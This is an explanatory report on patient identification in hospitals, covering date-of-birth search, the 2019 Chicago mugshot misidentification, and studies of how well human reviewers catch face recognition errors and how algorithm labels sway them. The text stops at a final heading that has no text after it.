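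When the software requires a date of birth before it can search, the clerk has to ask an open question, and the patient answers before anyone has seen a name. Scanning first and asking afterwards could in principle give the same protection, since the evidence is the same, but a clerk in a hurry can skip the question. The clerk can also read the date off the screen and ask the patient to agree with it, and a patient who is confused or hard of hearing may just say yes.

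The method depends on birth dates being accurate and well spread. Some patients don't know their birth date, as Ampamya and colleagues note of the Kenyan clinics, and a clerk may enter 1 January of an estimated year instead. If a hospital did this for 5 percent of its million patients, about 750 people would share each 1 January birth date, rather than 39. A typing error in the date excludes the right record from the search, so the system finds nobody and the clerk may create a duplicate. The clerk could search the whole database first, but a match would need more checking than usual because the record's birth date would differ from the one the patient gave.

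Restricting the search by date of birth is almost useless for twins, because the results can still include the person the algorithm is most likely to confuse with the patient. If only one twin has a record, the search may return it when the other first visits. The clerk needs a detail that differs between them, such as a first name or patient number.

The question also does not help with a patient who cannot answer, unless a relative or a document can supply the date. Staff then have to rely on what others tell them, which can go badly wrong, as it did in a case in Chicago.

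### A patient identified from a mugshot

On 29 April 2019, Chicago police found a man naked and unresponsive under a car, with severe facial injuries and no identification. Mercy Hospital admitted him as John Doe. No relatives came, so the hospital asked the police for help, a police spokesman said in KXLF's *Chicago families sue after a case of mistaken identity*. A witness had told the police that the man's name was Elijah Bennett. On 6 May they searched a database and found no Elijah Bennett, but they found an Alfonso Bennett. CBS News' *Family Of Misidentified Man Who Died In Hospice With Another Man's Family* reports that they then used mugshots to identify the patient as Alfonso.

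A week later, a hospital social worker phoned Alfonso Bennett's sister Rosie Brooks to say he was in intensive care. Brooks and another sister, Brenda Bennett-Johnson, went there and found a man on a ventilator, with a tube in his mouth and a badly beaten face. In CBS News' *Sisters Thought They Took Their Brother Off Life Support*, both women say they told staff they could not identify him as their brother, and staff kept replying that the police had identified him. Bennett was rarely in touch with his sisters, which may have made it harder for them to be sure.

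The sisters signed papers to take the man off the ventilator and allowed doctors to perform a tracheotomy, which opens the windpipe through the neck. He moved to hospice care and died on 23 May with Bennett-Johnson beside him. About a week later, while the family was planning the funeral, Alfonso Bennett came back from a trip. One of the sisters asked the funeral home to call the police, and the body went to the Cook County morgue. Fingerprints taken there identified the dead man as Elisha Brittman, who was not related to the Bennetts.

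Both families sued the city and the hospital that July. They allege that the sisters repeatedly expressed serious doubts, and that hospital staff blamed these on the man's injuries and the sisters' difficulty accepting the situation. Nathanson (2019), in *In case of mistaken identity, family finds relative is alive*, reports a further allegation that staff told the sisters they were in denial. The families also allege that the hospital told the sisters the man needed to come off life support, and that it was negligent in not insisting on fingerprints.

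When CBS News asked the hospital about its policy for unidentified patients, a spokesperson said only, "The family did identify this patient as their brother." The hospital later declined to comment on the lawsuit. The sisters did eventually accept the identification, since they made medical decisions as his family. How clearly they objected first and what staff told them remain in dispute. The reports of the lawsuit appeared within days of its filing, before any court could rule on either question.

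On the available evidence, the case was a failure of human face comparison. Someone apparently compared a mugshot with Brittman, who was badly injured, and concluded that they showed the same person. The phrase "for a face match" in CBS News' account of the database search could suggest that face recognition software picked out Alfonso Bennett, but the police searched by name, and the reports mention only mugshots, not an algorithm, a similarity score or a list of candidates. *Chicago PD Emphasizing Facial Recognition for Investigations* (Accurso) describes the force's growing use of face recognition to identify suspects, which shows that it had such tools at some point but not that anyone used them on Brittman.

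### Why the repeated confirmations added so little

By the time the man died, the police, the hospital and the family had all accepted that he was Alfonso Bennett, but all three depended on the mugshot. The hospital accepted the identity because the police had given it, and the sisters say they accepted it because the police and the hospital had. The police and the hospital then cited the sisters' acceptance as confirmation, and the police gave it as the reason fingerprints were unnecessary.

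Suppose each check has a 1 in 10 chance of accepting a wrong identity. Three people who check separately, using different evidence, will all accept it only 1 time in 1,000. If the second and third people adopt the first person's answer, all three will accept it 1 time in 10, the same as with a single check. The patient may even be in more danger than with a single check, because staff who see three people agree have less reason to keep looking.

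Two independent pieces of available evidence pointed away from Bennett. First, the witness gave the name Elijah, but the database returned Alfonso. The patient's real first name was Elisha. The mismatch did not prove that the police had the wrong man, but it was a good reason to look further. Second, the sisters did not recognise the patient. They knew their brother's face from life, whereas the police had only a photograph. The patient's injuries could reasonably explain the sisters' doubts, but the injuries made the mugshot comparison just as unreliable. If staff dismissed the sisters' doubts because of the injuries, as the families allege, they should have doubted the police identification for the same reason.

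Fingerprints would have been the most reliable way to identify him because the injuries to his face did not affect them, but nobody used them until he was dead. The police probably already had Brittman's on file, since he had a long criminal record, according to CBS News' *Identity Of Mystery Man At Mercy Hospital Solved*. Sources told CBS that the police take fingerprints only when someone commits a crime or is taken to the morgue. Bennett-Johnson recalled a nurse saying that he was not fingerprinted because of budget cuts.

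The wrong name also kept Brittman's family from finding him. His great-niece told CBS News that they had phoned Mercy and asked for Elisha Brittman, but the hospital had listed him as Alfonso Bennett. Officials declared the real Bennett dead. He lost his disability and Social Security benefits and received a bill from the hospital, WORLD's *Kicker* reports. After correcting its own record of such an error, a hospital still has to find everyone to whom it sent the wrong information.

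State senator Patricia Van Pelt blamed the police for the misidentification but argued that Mercy should not have called the family until it was absolutely sure. Her bill, as the Illinois Senate Democrats described it in February 2020, set out steps for hospitals with unidentified patients, such as fingerprinting them and filing a missing person report. If a possible relative came forward, the hospital would arrange a voluntary DNA test, so that a family's recognition of an injured face would no longer be the only evidence. The bill lapsed when the legislative session ended in January 2021, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 2309*, and Van Pelt reintroduced it the following month.

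## Can a reviewer see that two faces do not match?

The mistake in Chicago apparently began when someone compared a mugshot with a patient's face and thought they showed the same man. A clerk who confirms a face match usually has an easier job, because the patient is awake and uninjured. But when the match is wrong, the clerk is comparing two strangers whom an algorithm picked because they look alike.

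Edakoth and colleagues (2026) measured how often people notice such errors. They ran four commercial algorithms on good-quality portraits of about 2,100 people. All four rejected at most 1 percent of genuine pairs at the thresholds used. For each algorithm, the researchers collected false matches and sorted them into three ranges by the strictest threshold they passed. Matches in the lowest range passed a threshold set for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 but failed one set for 1 in 10,000. Those in the highest range passed at 1 in 100,000 but failed at 1 in a million.

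Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged 12 pairs from one algorithm: three false matches from each range and three genuine pairs. They answered on a seven-point scale, with no time limit and without seeing what the algorithm had decided. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different", which suits a hospital, where a clerk who is unsure should look further.

The volunteers accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches in the lowest range and 21 percent in the highest. People can therefore catch most false matches, even without training. However, the volunteers recognised only 67 percent of the genuine pairs. Both results are needed to judge a reviewer, because one who rejected every pair would catch every false match but confirm no genuine ones.

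### Ability and habit

Signal detection theory treats separately how well a reviewer can tell genuine pairs of faces from false ones and how readily she says "same". It assumes that genuine pairs look more alike to her on average, and that she says "same" when the perceived likeness passes her cut-off. Sensitivity (*d*′) is the distance between the average perceived likeness of genuine pairs and that of false pairs, in standard deviations. Response bias (*c*) is the distance of her cut-off from the midpoint between those averages.

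*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] ÷ 2

Here *H* is the share of genuine pairs she accepts and *F* is the share of false matches she accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A *d*′ of zero means she is guessing, and a positive *c* means she leans towards "different". For the lowest range,

*d*′ = 0.44 − (−1.37) = 1.81

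*c* = −(0.44 − 1.37) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.46

| False match rates that bound the range | False matches accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10.4% (calculated from *d*′ and *c*) | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

For comparison, people score between 1.64 and 1.75 on the short and combined forms of the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard laboratory test. The false matches in the highest range were harder than this test.

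Since *H* is the same in every row, *c* has to fall whenever *F* rises. The simpler explanation for the fall is that the strangers in the hardest pairs looked more alike, not that the volunteers became less careful with them. The volunteers saw all the pairs in random order and could not know which range a pair came from.

Edakoth and colleagues also write that detection rates "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting, but their results show a drop from 91.5 to 79 percent. The share of false matches that people accepted more than doubled.

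### Fewer errors, but harder ones

A stricter threshold mostly removes strangers whom a person would also have told apart, and leaves the closest lookalikes. Even so, it lets far fewer errors through. In a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold set for 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches: 900 in the lowest range, 90 in the middle, 9 in the highest and 1 beyond it. The study tested no pairs beyond the highest range, so suppose that reviewers would accept that last one. They would then accept

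900 × 0.085 + 90 × 0.104 + 9 × 0.21 + 1 ≈ 89

| Threshold set for a false match rate of | False matches per million comparisons | Accepted by reviewers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 89 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3 | 29% |

A hospital is right to tighten its threshold, but it shouldn't expect staff to catch the same share of the remaining errors as before.

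The choice of algorithm mattered too, although all four were similarly accurate. In the highest range, the published values of *d*′ and *c* imply that reviewers accepted about 17 percent of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24 percent from a third and 29 percent from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on facial features more like those people use. But each algorithm contributed only three pairs to a range, so one or two unusually close lookalikes could explain much of the gap. Ordinary accuracy tests don't include a reviewer, so a hospital can't use them to learn which algorithm's mistakes its staff would notice.

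### One wrong match in 10,000

Three quarters of the pairs in the test were false matches, whereas nearly all the matches a hospital system presents should be right. Suppose the system presents 10,000 matches and one is false, from the highest range. At the measured rates,

correct matches rejected = 9,999 × 0.33 ≈ 3,300

chance of catching the wrong match = 1 − 0.21 = 79%

Staff would have to recheck about 3,300 correctly identified patients for a four in five chance of finding one error. No check-in desk could sustain that. A clerk whose rejections are nearly always wrong will probably start accepting more matches, which changes her cut-off but not her ability to tell faces apart. If *d*′ stays at 1.24, the formulas give the resulting drop in the share of wrong matches she catches.

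| Correct matches rejected | Number out of 9,999 | Chance of catching the wrong match |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3,300 | 79% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 48% |
| 5% | 500 | 34% |
| 1% | 100 | 14% |

The figures in the lower rows are approximate, because the formulas assume that impressions of genuine and false pairs are equally spread out, and the volunteers' answers were more scattered for genuine pairs. They still show clearly enough that a clerk who rarely holds up the queue will also rarely catch a close lookalike by eye.

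This is a pessimistic case because the researchers deliberately chose hard pairs. For each algorithm, the genuine pairs were the three with the lowest scores that still passed its strictest threshold. Most patients resemble their own photographs more closely than these pairs did. The false matches were the highest-scoring in each range. Seeing so many false matches may also have encouraged the volunteers to answer "different". With ordinary patients, staff should be able to accept many more correct matches without missing more wrong ones.

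Other features of the test made it easier than hospital work. The photographs were clear and frontal, the researchers had removed twins, and a larger database would contain closer lookalikes. The volunteers also did not know the algorithm's answer, which can sway a reviewer. The rarity of mismatches is a further problem. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) cites laboratory work on photo-ID checks in which people detected mismatches less well when only 10 percent of pairs were mismatched. That rate is still a thousand times higher than one in 10,000.

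### What passport officers gain from experience

An Australian study came closer to the situation at a check-in desk because it used live people. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, had 34 students approach 30 officers at their desks in the Sydney passport office. For each student, the officer had ten seconds to study a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking one. Officers rejected 6 percent of the right photographs and accepted 14 percent of the wrong ones.

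In the example of 10,000 matches, a reviewer with those rates would reject about 600 correct matches and have an 86 percent chance of catching the wrong one. That is much better than the 2026 result, but the officers had easier comparisons to make. The photographs were only days old, and the researchers picked each lookalike from 17 students of the same sex, whereas an algorithm may search hundreds of thousands of records.

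The officers had worked for more than eight years on average, and nearly all had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces part by part. Neither the experience nor the training seems to have helped much. Length of service did not predict accuracy, and on the original Glasgow test the officers scored 79.2 percent, while the general population scored 81.3 percent. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely find out whether they were right. A hospital clerk may also never hear about a wrong match she accepted, because any harm shows up later and on another ward.

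Officers' accuracy varied far more than experience could explain. Across the tests, some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70 percent on tasks where guessing would give 50. A hospital that tested its staff could assign doubtful matches to those who are good at comparing faces, although it would need enough of them to cover every shift.

The 2015 study gave passport staff a harder task, which resembles a hospital search that returns a list of candidates. They saw an applicant's photograph above eight faces that an algorithm had picked from a database of more than a million. They had 18 seconds to choose the applicant or decide that none of the eight matched. Half the lists included another photograph of the applicant, often many years old.

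| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists as part of their work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Passport staff who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better than untrained people. The specialists did better than both groups, mainly because they picked the wrong face less often. When the applicant was in the list, the specialists were as likely as the others to say that nobody matched. The study had only seven specialists, so it can't separate the effect of training from natural ability, feedback from colleagues or a tendency for people who are good at the work to stay in it.

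Training is the usual remedy for poor face matching, but researchers were slow to test it. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019) reports only one earlier published evaluation of a professional course, from the 1970s. Edakoth and colleagues cite more recent work in which inexperienced people improved after learning to focus on specific facial features. The content of a course evidently matters, and the Sydney results give reason to doubt that a short module will make receptionists accurate.

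### Whether people and algorithms confuse the same faces

Staff confirmation helps most when people and software make different mistakes. If both tend to make mistakes on the same patients, the check is least reliable for the patients the software is most likely to misidentify.

There is some evidence that people and algorithms share weaknesses in comparing faces. In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021), Dooley, Downing and colleagues showed pairs of celebrity photographs to 545 US residents and to several algorithms. The participants judged 76.7 percent of darker-skinned pairs correctly and 80.9 percent of lighter-skinned ones, and they did worse with women (76.1 percent) than with men (81.6 percent). Six algorithms that the researchers had trained showed the same weaknesses to a similar degree. Two of the three commercial systems made too few errors to reveal a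 pattern. Participants were also slightly more accurate, by 1 percentage point, with faces of their own skin type. Psychologists use the term "other-race effect" for the broader tendency to recognise faces of one's own race more accurately.

Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification*, found that people and software do not always share the same weaknesses. They tested 105 untrained people on 20 difficult pairs of Black and White faces. Scores gave the chance that a person would rate a random genuine pair as more alike than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. People typically scored between 0.60 and 0.67, while two leading commercial algorithms made no errors for either race. But the researchers had selected pairs that people and an older algorithm got wrong. A clerk who confirms matches has the opposite problem, because any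 wrong match she sees is one the current algorithm got wrong. The study leaves open how often people would catch those errors.

Newer research suggests considerable overlap between the faces that people find alike and those that algorithms do. *The influence of face recognition ability and race on the relationship between...* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms with 4,000 people. In a university news report on the study, *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are*, Roddel (2026) says that people and algorithms usually agreed on which faces look alike, and that people with a talent for faces agreed with the software more. Even a skilled receptionist may therefore see the likeness that produced a false match. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page whose results date from March 2025, explains that false matches arise mainly because the two faces are anatomically similar,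 and that they occur even in perfect photographs. But the overlap can't be complete, since the volunteers in the 2026 test rejected most of the algorithms' false matches. People can also use scars and other marks that software may ignore.

The make-up of the database can matter as much as the reviewer's background. In the 2015 passport study, people did better with non-Caucasian faces (52.3 percent correct) than with Caucasian ones (48.1 percent), the reverse of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that the algorithm found closer lookalikes for Caucasian applicants because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian. If they are right, a hospital's most confusing false matches may come from the group that makes up most of its patients.

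Children's faces are harder to match for both people and software. In a separate experiment in the 2015 study, students chose correctly from 45.1 percent of the lists for adults but 39.0 percent of those for children aged 6 to 13, even though less time had passed between the children's photographs. Algorithms also miss more matches among children as they grow. Grother quotes a notice in which Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to make a false match among children under 13, whose distinctive features may not have fully developed. Having a person check the match is therefore a weak safeguard against a wrong match when the patient is a child.

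### Clinical staff and sick patients

None of these experiments tested nurses or receptionists. Untrained volunteers are probably a fair guide to how well clinical staff can compare strangers' faces, since experienced passport officers did no better than the public. They are a worse guide to how staff perform with a queue waiting and a telephone ringing. People are extremely accurate with faces they know, so a radiotherapist who has treated a patient every day for three weeks should notice the wrong photograph far more reliably than a clerk meeting that patient for the first time.

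The lack of evidence on patients is a bigger gap. The 2026 test used neutral, evenly lit faces, and the youngest children in the passport study were six, so neither gives an error rate for babies or for people with swelling, burns or a breathing tube. Masks are the only hospital obstacle with some direct evidence. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face...*, reports that 61 forensic examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed untrained people when one face in each pair wore a mask, but few hospitals have a forensic examiner at the front desk.

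Injury also causes some of the errors that algorithms still make, so the software is likely to help staff least when the face is hardest to read.

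## What changes when the reviewer sees the algorithm's answer

The volunteers in the 2026 experiment judged each pair of faces without knowing the algorithm's decision. A hospital clerk always knows it, because the system asks her to confirm a match only after declaring one. Psychologists have studied the effect of knowing by showing people two faces with an answer already on the screen, and have found that correct answers generally help people and wrong ones generally mislead them.

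### A label beside the faces

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments modelled on airport passport gates, where an officer supervises software that compares travellers with their passport photographs. Each experiment had 30 participants, all students at the University of Kent. Every student judged 210 pairs of a studio portrait and a student ID photograph, and only 15 of the pairs showed different people.

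Each pair had a coloured label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". The researchers, not an algorithm, assigned these labels. In the first two experiments, 60 percent of the labels were correct, 20 percent were wrong and 20 percent read "unresolved", and the researchers warned the students that some were wrong.

In the first experiment, the students were told to ignore the labels but couldn't fully do so. They accepted 39 percent of mismatched pairs labeled "same" and 31 percent of those labeled "different." In the second experiment, the students were told to check each pair carefully before deciding, which is roughly what a hospital asks of its staff.

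| Label on the screen | Genuine pairs accepted | Mismatches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "Same" | 85% | 52% |
| "Unresolved" | 74% | 31% |
| "Different" | 66% | 30% |

Students therefore did worse with a wrong answer than with no answer. They accepted about half of the mismatches with a "same" label, but fewer than a third when the label left the decision to them. A correct "different" label hardly helped them catch mismatches. The labels mainly helped students accept more of the genuine pairs.

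These percentages are imprecise. Each student saw only three mismatches labelled "same", so the 52 percent comes from 90 judgements. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant, but its true size could be much larger or smaller.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to build trust before any errors appeared. They included no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs, and for the first 70 they also told the students whether each answer was right. The last 70 pairs included wrong labels again. In those pairs, accuracy on mismatches was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one, compared with 22 points in the second experiment.

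A hospital clerk's situation is similar but more extreme, since she may see thousands of correct matches before a wrong one. But the 39-point figure is weak evidence, because each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch in that last block. Across both kinds of wrong label, accuracy was significantly lower than in the first experiment but not the second. The wrong labels also came at the end of a long session, when people tend to miss more mismatches anyway.

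### Do people stop looking?

A reviewer might accept a wrong match because she relies on the algorithm's answer and hardly examines the faces. Or she might examine them just as closely but require less resemblance before she says "same". Signal detection theory can distinguish these explanations. Her sensitivity (*d*′) should fall if she looks less carefully, but if she lowers her standard, *d*′ should stay about the same while her response bias (*c*) moves towards "same".

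Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, ran the clearest test of this. They recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity photographs. The rest rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit, on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. One group saw no labels. The others saw a "same" or "different" label on every pair, which the researchers attributed either to a computer or to a person. For each pair, half the volunteers in each labelled group saw "same" and half saw "different", so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

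| Label | Genuine pairs accepted | Mismatches accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The difference in *c* between the two labels was clear, while the differences in *d*′ were within the margin of error. Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels shifted the volunteers' standard without reducing their attention to the faces. The *d*′ with a "same" label is a little lower than the others, so a small loss of attention is possible. But a second measure of sensitivity, which uses the whole rating scale, hardly changed.

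The students' answers in Kent show a similar pattern. Putting the percentages from the second experiment into the formulas for *d*′ and *c* gives these approximate values:

| Label in the second Kent experiment | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| "Same" | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| "Unresolved" | 1.14 | −0.07 |
| "Different" | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The "same" label slightly lowered sensitivity and greatly lowered the standard for answering "same". These values are rougher than Howard's because they come from group averages, but they also suggest that a shift in standard explains most of the effect.

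The shift matters most for a reviewer who is undecided. On average, the volunteers in Maryland rated the same pair only 0.39 points higher on the seven-point scale when its label was "same" than when it was "different". But a small shift can move someone near the middle of the scale from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person". In a hospital, a clerk who is not sure should ask the patient another question, while one who is somewhat certain could go ahead.

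The label had almost the same influence whether volunteers believed it came from a computer or a person, even though more of them distrusted other people (18 percent) than computers (8 percent). If this holds in hospitals, a note that a colleague has already confirmed the patient's identity could sway a clerk as much as the software does. Masks may add to the problem. A 2022 replication by Barragan and colleagues found that labels had more influence when the faces were masked, according to Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*.

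### How much an accurate aid helps

The labels in Kent and Maryland were wrong far more often than a modern algorithm would be. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) tested more accurate aids in five online experiments with members of the British public. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with a line such as "Computer says: same" on the screen. Half the pairs in each set were mismatches. A control group judged both sets without help.

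The researchers used a real algorithm that got every pair right, so they created errors by reversing its decision on some pairs, usually those with scores closest to its threshold. In most of the experiments, they told people exactly how accurate the aid was and asked them to correct any decision they thought was wrong.

| Accuracy of the aid | What differed | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the aid |
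|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Answer only | 75% | 83% |
| 97.6% | Answer and similarity score | 76% | 87% |
| 92.9% | People knew its accuracy | 77% | 84% |
| 92.9% | People did not know its accuracy | 74% | 81% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs that people find easy | 75% | 83% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs that people find hard | 77% | 83% |
| 54.8% | People knew its accuracy | 74% | 74% |
| 54.8% | People did not know its accuracy | 76% | 75% |

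Every accurate aid helped, while the control groups did not improve. The gains were largest on the pairs that people found hardest to judge alone. In the first experiment, seeing a correct answer raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on genuine pairs but only 3 on mismatches. In a hospital, the aid would therefore mainly keep staff from rejecting the right patient.

Yet in each case people did worse than the accurate aid would have done alone. Someone who copied every answer from the 97.6 percent aid would have made 2 mistakes in 84 pairs. People who made their own decisions averaged about 14, so on average they must have overruled at least 12 of the aid's correct answers, or about one in seven.

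People also tended to miss the aid's errors. In the first experiment, accuracy on mismatches that the aid labelled "same" was 15 points lower than when people judged those pairs without the aid. This figure is uncertain because only two mismatches had wrong labels, but a later experiment also found that wrong labels lowered accuracy. In that experiment, Carragher and Hancock put some of the errors on pairs that at least 89 percent of people had judged correctly without help. Accuracy on these pairs fell, and people still did worse than the aid alone, although the researchers had expected them to correct these obvious errors and so outperform it.

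The least accurate aid did little harm, even when the researchers told people only that it was right on "most" trials. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people can sense roughly how reliable an aid is, perhaps by noticing when it gets an easy pair wrong. That ability would protect staff from a bad system, but it could work against them with a good one, because they would learn to rely on it after months of correct matches.

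A follow-up experiment measured trust more directly in 160 Americans, using an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82 percent without the aid to 91 percent with it. People who said beforehand that they trusted the aid gained more from it than those who did not. But on the pairs it got wrong, people who trusted it were right 78 percent of the time without its answer and 53 percent with it. Trust that keeps a clerk from overruling correct matches may therefore also lead her to accept a wrong one.

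General attitudes to AI seem to matter less than trust in a particular system. Mueller and colleagues found no relation between people's scores on a questionnaire about trust in AI and how far they followed the algorithm. A hospital probably can't identify the staff most likely to accept a wrong match by asking how they feel about AI in general.

### Why rare errors get through

In most of these experiments half the pairs were mismatches, whereas a clerk may see one wrong match in thousands. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people working without an algorithm missed 25 percent of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50 percent when a tenth were. They also cite later work that found the same effect among professionals.

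Part of the explanation is that accepting nearly everything becomes a sensible way to avoid mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wants as many correct answers as possible. If *m* is the share of matches that are wrong and *g* is the share that are right, signal detection theory says that her best cut-off is

*c* = ln(*m* ÷ *g*) ÷ *d*′

where ln is the natural logarithm. When wrong and right matches are equally common, *c* is zero and she leans neither way. As wrong matches become rarer, *c* becomes more negative and she should say "same" more readily. The table uses a *d*′ of 1.24, the value for the closest lookalikes in the 2026 experiment.

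| Share of matches that are wrong | Best cut-off (*c*) | Wrong matches she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 27% |
| 1 in 10 | −1.77 | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | −3.71 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −7.43 | Nearly 100% |

If one match in 10,000 is wrong, a reviewer gets the most correct answers by accepting every match. She would be right 99.99 percent of the time and catch no errors.

If a wrong match does more harm than a needless recheck, the calculation has to multiply *m* by the harm of accepting a wrong match and *g* by the harm of rejecting a right one. A neutral cut-off would then be best at one error in 10,000 only if accepting a wrong match were 9,999 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If a recheck takes two minutes, that means treating one wrong match as equal to about 333 hours of lost staff time. A hospital might well accept that, given what a wrong drug can do to a patient.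 But a clerk with a queue notices the two minutes and will probably never hear about the wrong match.

People are more cautious than the formula implies. In the 2014 experiment, where a tenth of the pairs were mismatches, they caught about half of the mismatches. Nobody has measured how many they would catch if only one pair in 10,000 were a mismatch and they could see an algorithm's answer on the screen.

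### What rarity does when an algorithm helps

Mueller and colleagues came closer to these conditions by making only 16 of 160 pairs mismatches. They told participants in London that about 10 percent of pairs were mismatches and that the algorithm had been over 99.9 percent accurate on similar tests. Participants rated each pair without the algorithm's help and then rated it again with that help. One group of 54 saw the algorithm's similarity score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

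Both groups improved by about the same amount. Nobody scored 100 percent, although copying the algorithm's answers would have achieved it. The group that saw only the decision leaned more towards answering "match", and this bias grew quickly during the first part of the task. In the other group, the bias grew later and by a smaller amount.

The drift was already present in people's first ratings, which they gave before seeing the algorithm's answer for that pair. Hiding the answer until staff commit to a judgement would therefore not stop them from expecting the next match to be right, because they base that expectation on all the earlier matches.

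The plain "match" label may not have caused this bias. A third group of 111 people judged the same pairs without any algorithm, and they leaned towards "match" about as much as the people who saw only its decisions. The rarity of mismatches may therefore be enough to explain the bias. The similarity score seems to have reduced it, perhaps because people could see when a score was close to the algorithm's threshold. The comparison with the third group is imperfect, because its members had rated all the faces for similarity before they decided whether each pair matched.

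Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the algorithm's score. People who saw it changed their ratings a lot when the score was far from the threshold and much less when it was close. People who saw only the decision changed their ratings by similar amounts either way. Carragher and Hancock, however, found no significant gain in accuracy from adding a score. Both teams put their scores on a simple scale with the threshold at 0.5, but a receptionist may not understand a vendor's raw score. The score would be least useful for a twin or another very close lookalike, who could score well above the threshold.

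The algorithm in the London experiment made no errors, so the results can't show how often people would catch a wrong match. But the results suggest that a single session is enough for staff to start expecting correct matches.

### Giving way despite doubt

A reviewer can also notice that two faces look different and accept the match anyway, because she assumes the computer is more likely to be right or because she doesn't want to hold up the queue. She has looked carefully, and her standard for a match may not have changed, but she has not acted on her own judgement. The sisters in Chicago, who said they had doubts but still signed the papers, may be an example.

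None of these experiments isolates deference to the label. Howard's rating scale can show whether people lost sensitivity, but it records only the answer they chose to give. If a volunteer privately thought two people were different but moved her rating towards the label out of deference, her answer would look the same as if her standard had shifted. Deference seems less likely on an anonymous paper form than at a hospital desk, where a supervisor may be watching, but the data can't rule it out.

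The results with accurate aids are even harder to interpret. People averaged a *d*′ of 1.67 alone and 2.34 with the 97.6 percent accurate aid, but someone who copied the aid's answers without looking at the faces would have a *d*′ of 3.96. The improvement could therefore come entirely from using the aid's answers, and doesn't mean that people examined the faces more closely.

Mueller and colleagues had the most suitable design because they recorded each person's opinion of a pair of faces before and after showing the algorithm's answer, so they could see people change their minds. But the algorithm was always right, so following it was sensible, and nobody had to choose between their own correct judgement and a wrong answer. An experiment could test whether people defer to a wrong answer by recording a person's judgement, showing her a wrong match, and asking separately what she believes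 and what she would do. If she accepted the match while still believing the faces were different, she would be deferring to the algorithm.

The distinction affects what a hospital should change. Staff who hardly look may need more time or fewer distractions. Staff who look carefully and then defer to the algorithm need to know that they can stop a match without getting into trouble. Better training in comparing faces would do little for them.

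### Does a human reviewer always add safety?

In a hospital, accepting a wrong match usually does more harm than rejecting a correct one. The results with accurate aids, in which people made about 14 mistakes where the aid made 2, count both kinds of mistake equally, so they don't show that a hospital would do better without reviewers. A reviewer who can only accept a match the system has declared or ask for another check cannot create a false match. Even the students in Kent, who accepted 52 percent of mismatches with a "same" label, would have stopped the other 48 percent.

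A reviewer therefore adds some protection if everything else stays the same. But a hospital may loosen its matching threshold because it expects staff to catch the extra errors. Based on estimates from the 2026 experiment, a threshold set for a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, with no reviewer, would let 10 false matches through per million comparisons. If the hospital loosened the threshold to 1 in 10,000 and added a reviewer, the system would produce 100 false matches per million and the reviewer would accept about 12 of them. Patients would be slightly worse off than with the stricter threshold and no reviewer. The estimate of 12 is also probably too low, because the volunteers in the experiment had not seen the algorithm's answer.

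Reviewers who can overrule a "no match" result can also introduce false matches. Software acting alone would have rejected every mismatch correctly labeled "different", but the students in Kent accepted 30 percent of them and the volunteers in Maryland accepted 17 percent.

In a clinic, many checks will fail for the right patient because of a mask, an injury or a poor photograph. Staff will overrule these failures and usually be right. Howard and colleagues warn that people who work with such systems may get into the habit of explaining failures away. A clerk who has overruled fifty false alarms may then overrule a correct one when the wrong record is open.

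A clerk who rejects a correct match and then searches by name may also pick the wrong patient or create a duplicate record. If she rejects many correct matches, these mistakes could offset some of the benefit of catching the rare wrong match. None of the experiments measured what happens after a rejection.

### What laboratory volunteers lack

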